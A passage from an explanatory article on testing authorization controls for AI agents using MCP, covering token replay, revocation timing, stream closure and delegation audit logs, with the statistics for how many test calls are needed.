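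The official MCP Registry should now pass the name test because its maintainers have fixed the container-image flaw. It would probably fail the lapsed-domain test, since they have announced no plan to recheck domain ownership. An MCP server without DPoP or mutual TLS will fail the replay test. MCP no longer has sessions, so in the session test the tester has to sign out of the application instead.

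### Passes that mean nothing

A refusal shows that a check works only if the call would have succeeded without that check. In the replay test, the call from the second computer may fail because the computer is outside the company's firewall or because the token expired during copying. The tester should first make a successful call from that computer with its own token and key, then try the copied token immediately. For the wrong-service test, the tester should also confirm that the booking service accepts a correct token, because a broken server that rejects every call would otherwise pass.

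A lack of updates during the stream test is just as ambiguous, because none would arrive if the fare never changed, whether or not the agent had closed the stream. A second test customer with valid permission should therefore watch the same fare. If that customer receives a new price and the first one doesn't, the tester knows there was an update to withhold. Any webhook the first customer registered needs the same check.

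The tester should also check the seller's records for effects instead of relying on error messages, because a server might return "refused" to the travel agent after already sending the charge to the payment provider.

One call may not reach the faulty server. Suppose the booking agent runs on eight servers, one of which still accepts revoked tokens, and each call goes to a server at random. The chance that *n* calls all miss the faulty one is

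(7/8)ⁿ

A single call misses it 87.5% of the time. It takes 23 calls to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so it's much easier to ask the supplier for a way to address each server directly.

Repetition matters more for revocation notices, which can go missing on some days and not on others. If the tester revokes 30 tokens at different times and every server refuses all of them within the limit, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. With independent trials, a system that fails 9.5% of the time would pass all 30 about once in 20 attempts:

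(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

To measure the exposure window, the tester can send one harmless call a second to each server and record when the last one succeeds. The longest time from the revocation to a successful call is the figure to compare with the contract, because an average would hide a single server that took an hour to stop accepting calls.

The middle-agent test needs better records than most companies keep. When the payment agent's charge goes through, the auditor must determine whether the charge used the revoked booking agent's authority or another customer's. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft, notes that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what or how the authorization changed. The auditor can't tell whose authority was used from a log that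 contains only "payment agent charged $240". The buyer should require each charge to carry an identifier for the permission behind it, and should check for this before running the test, because nobody can add it to the log afterwards.
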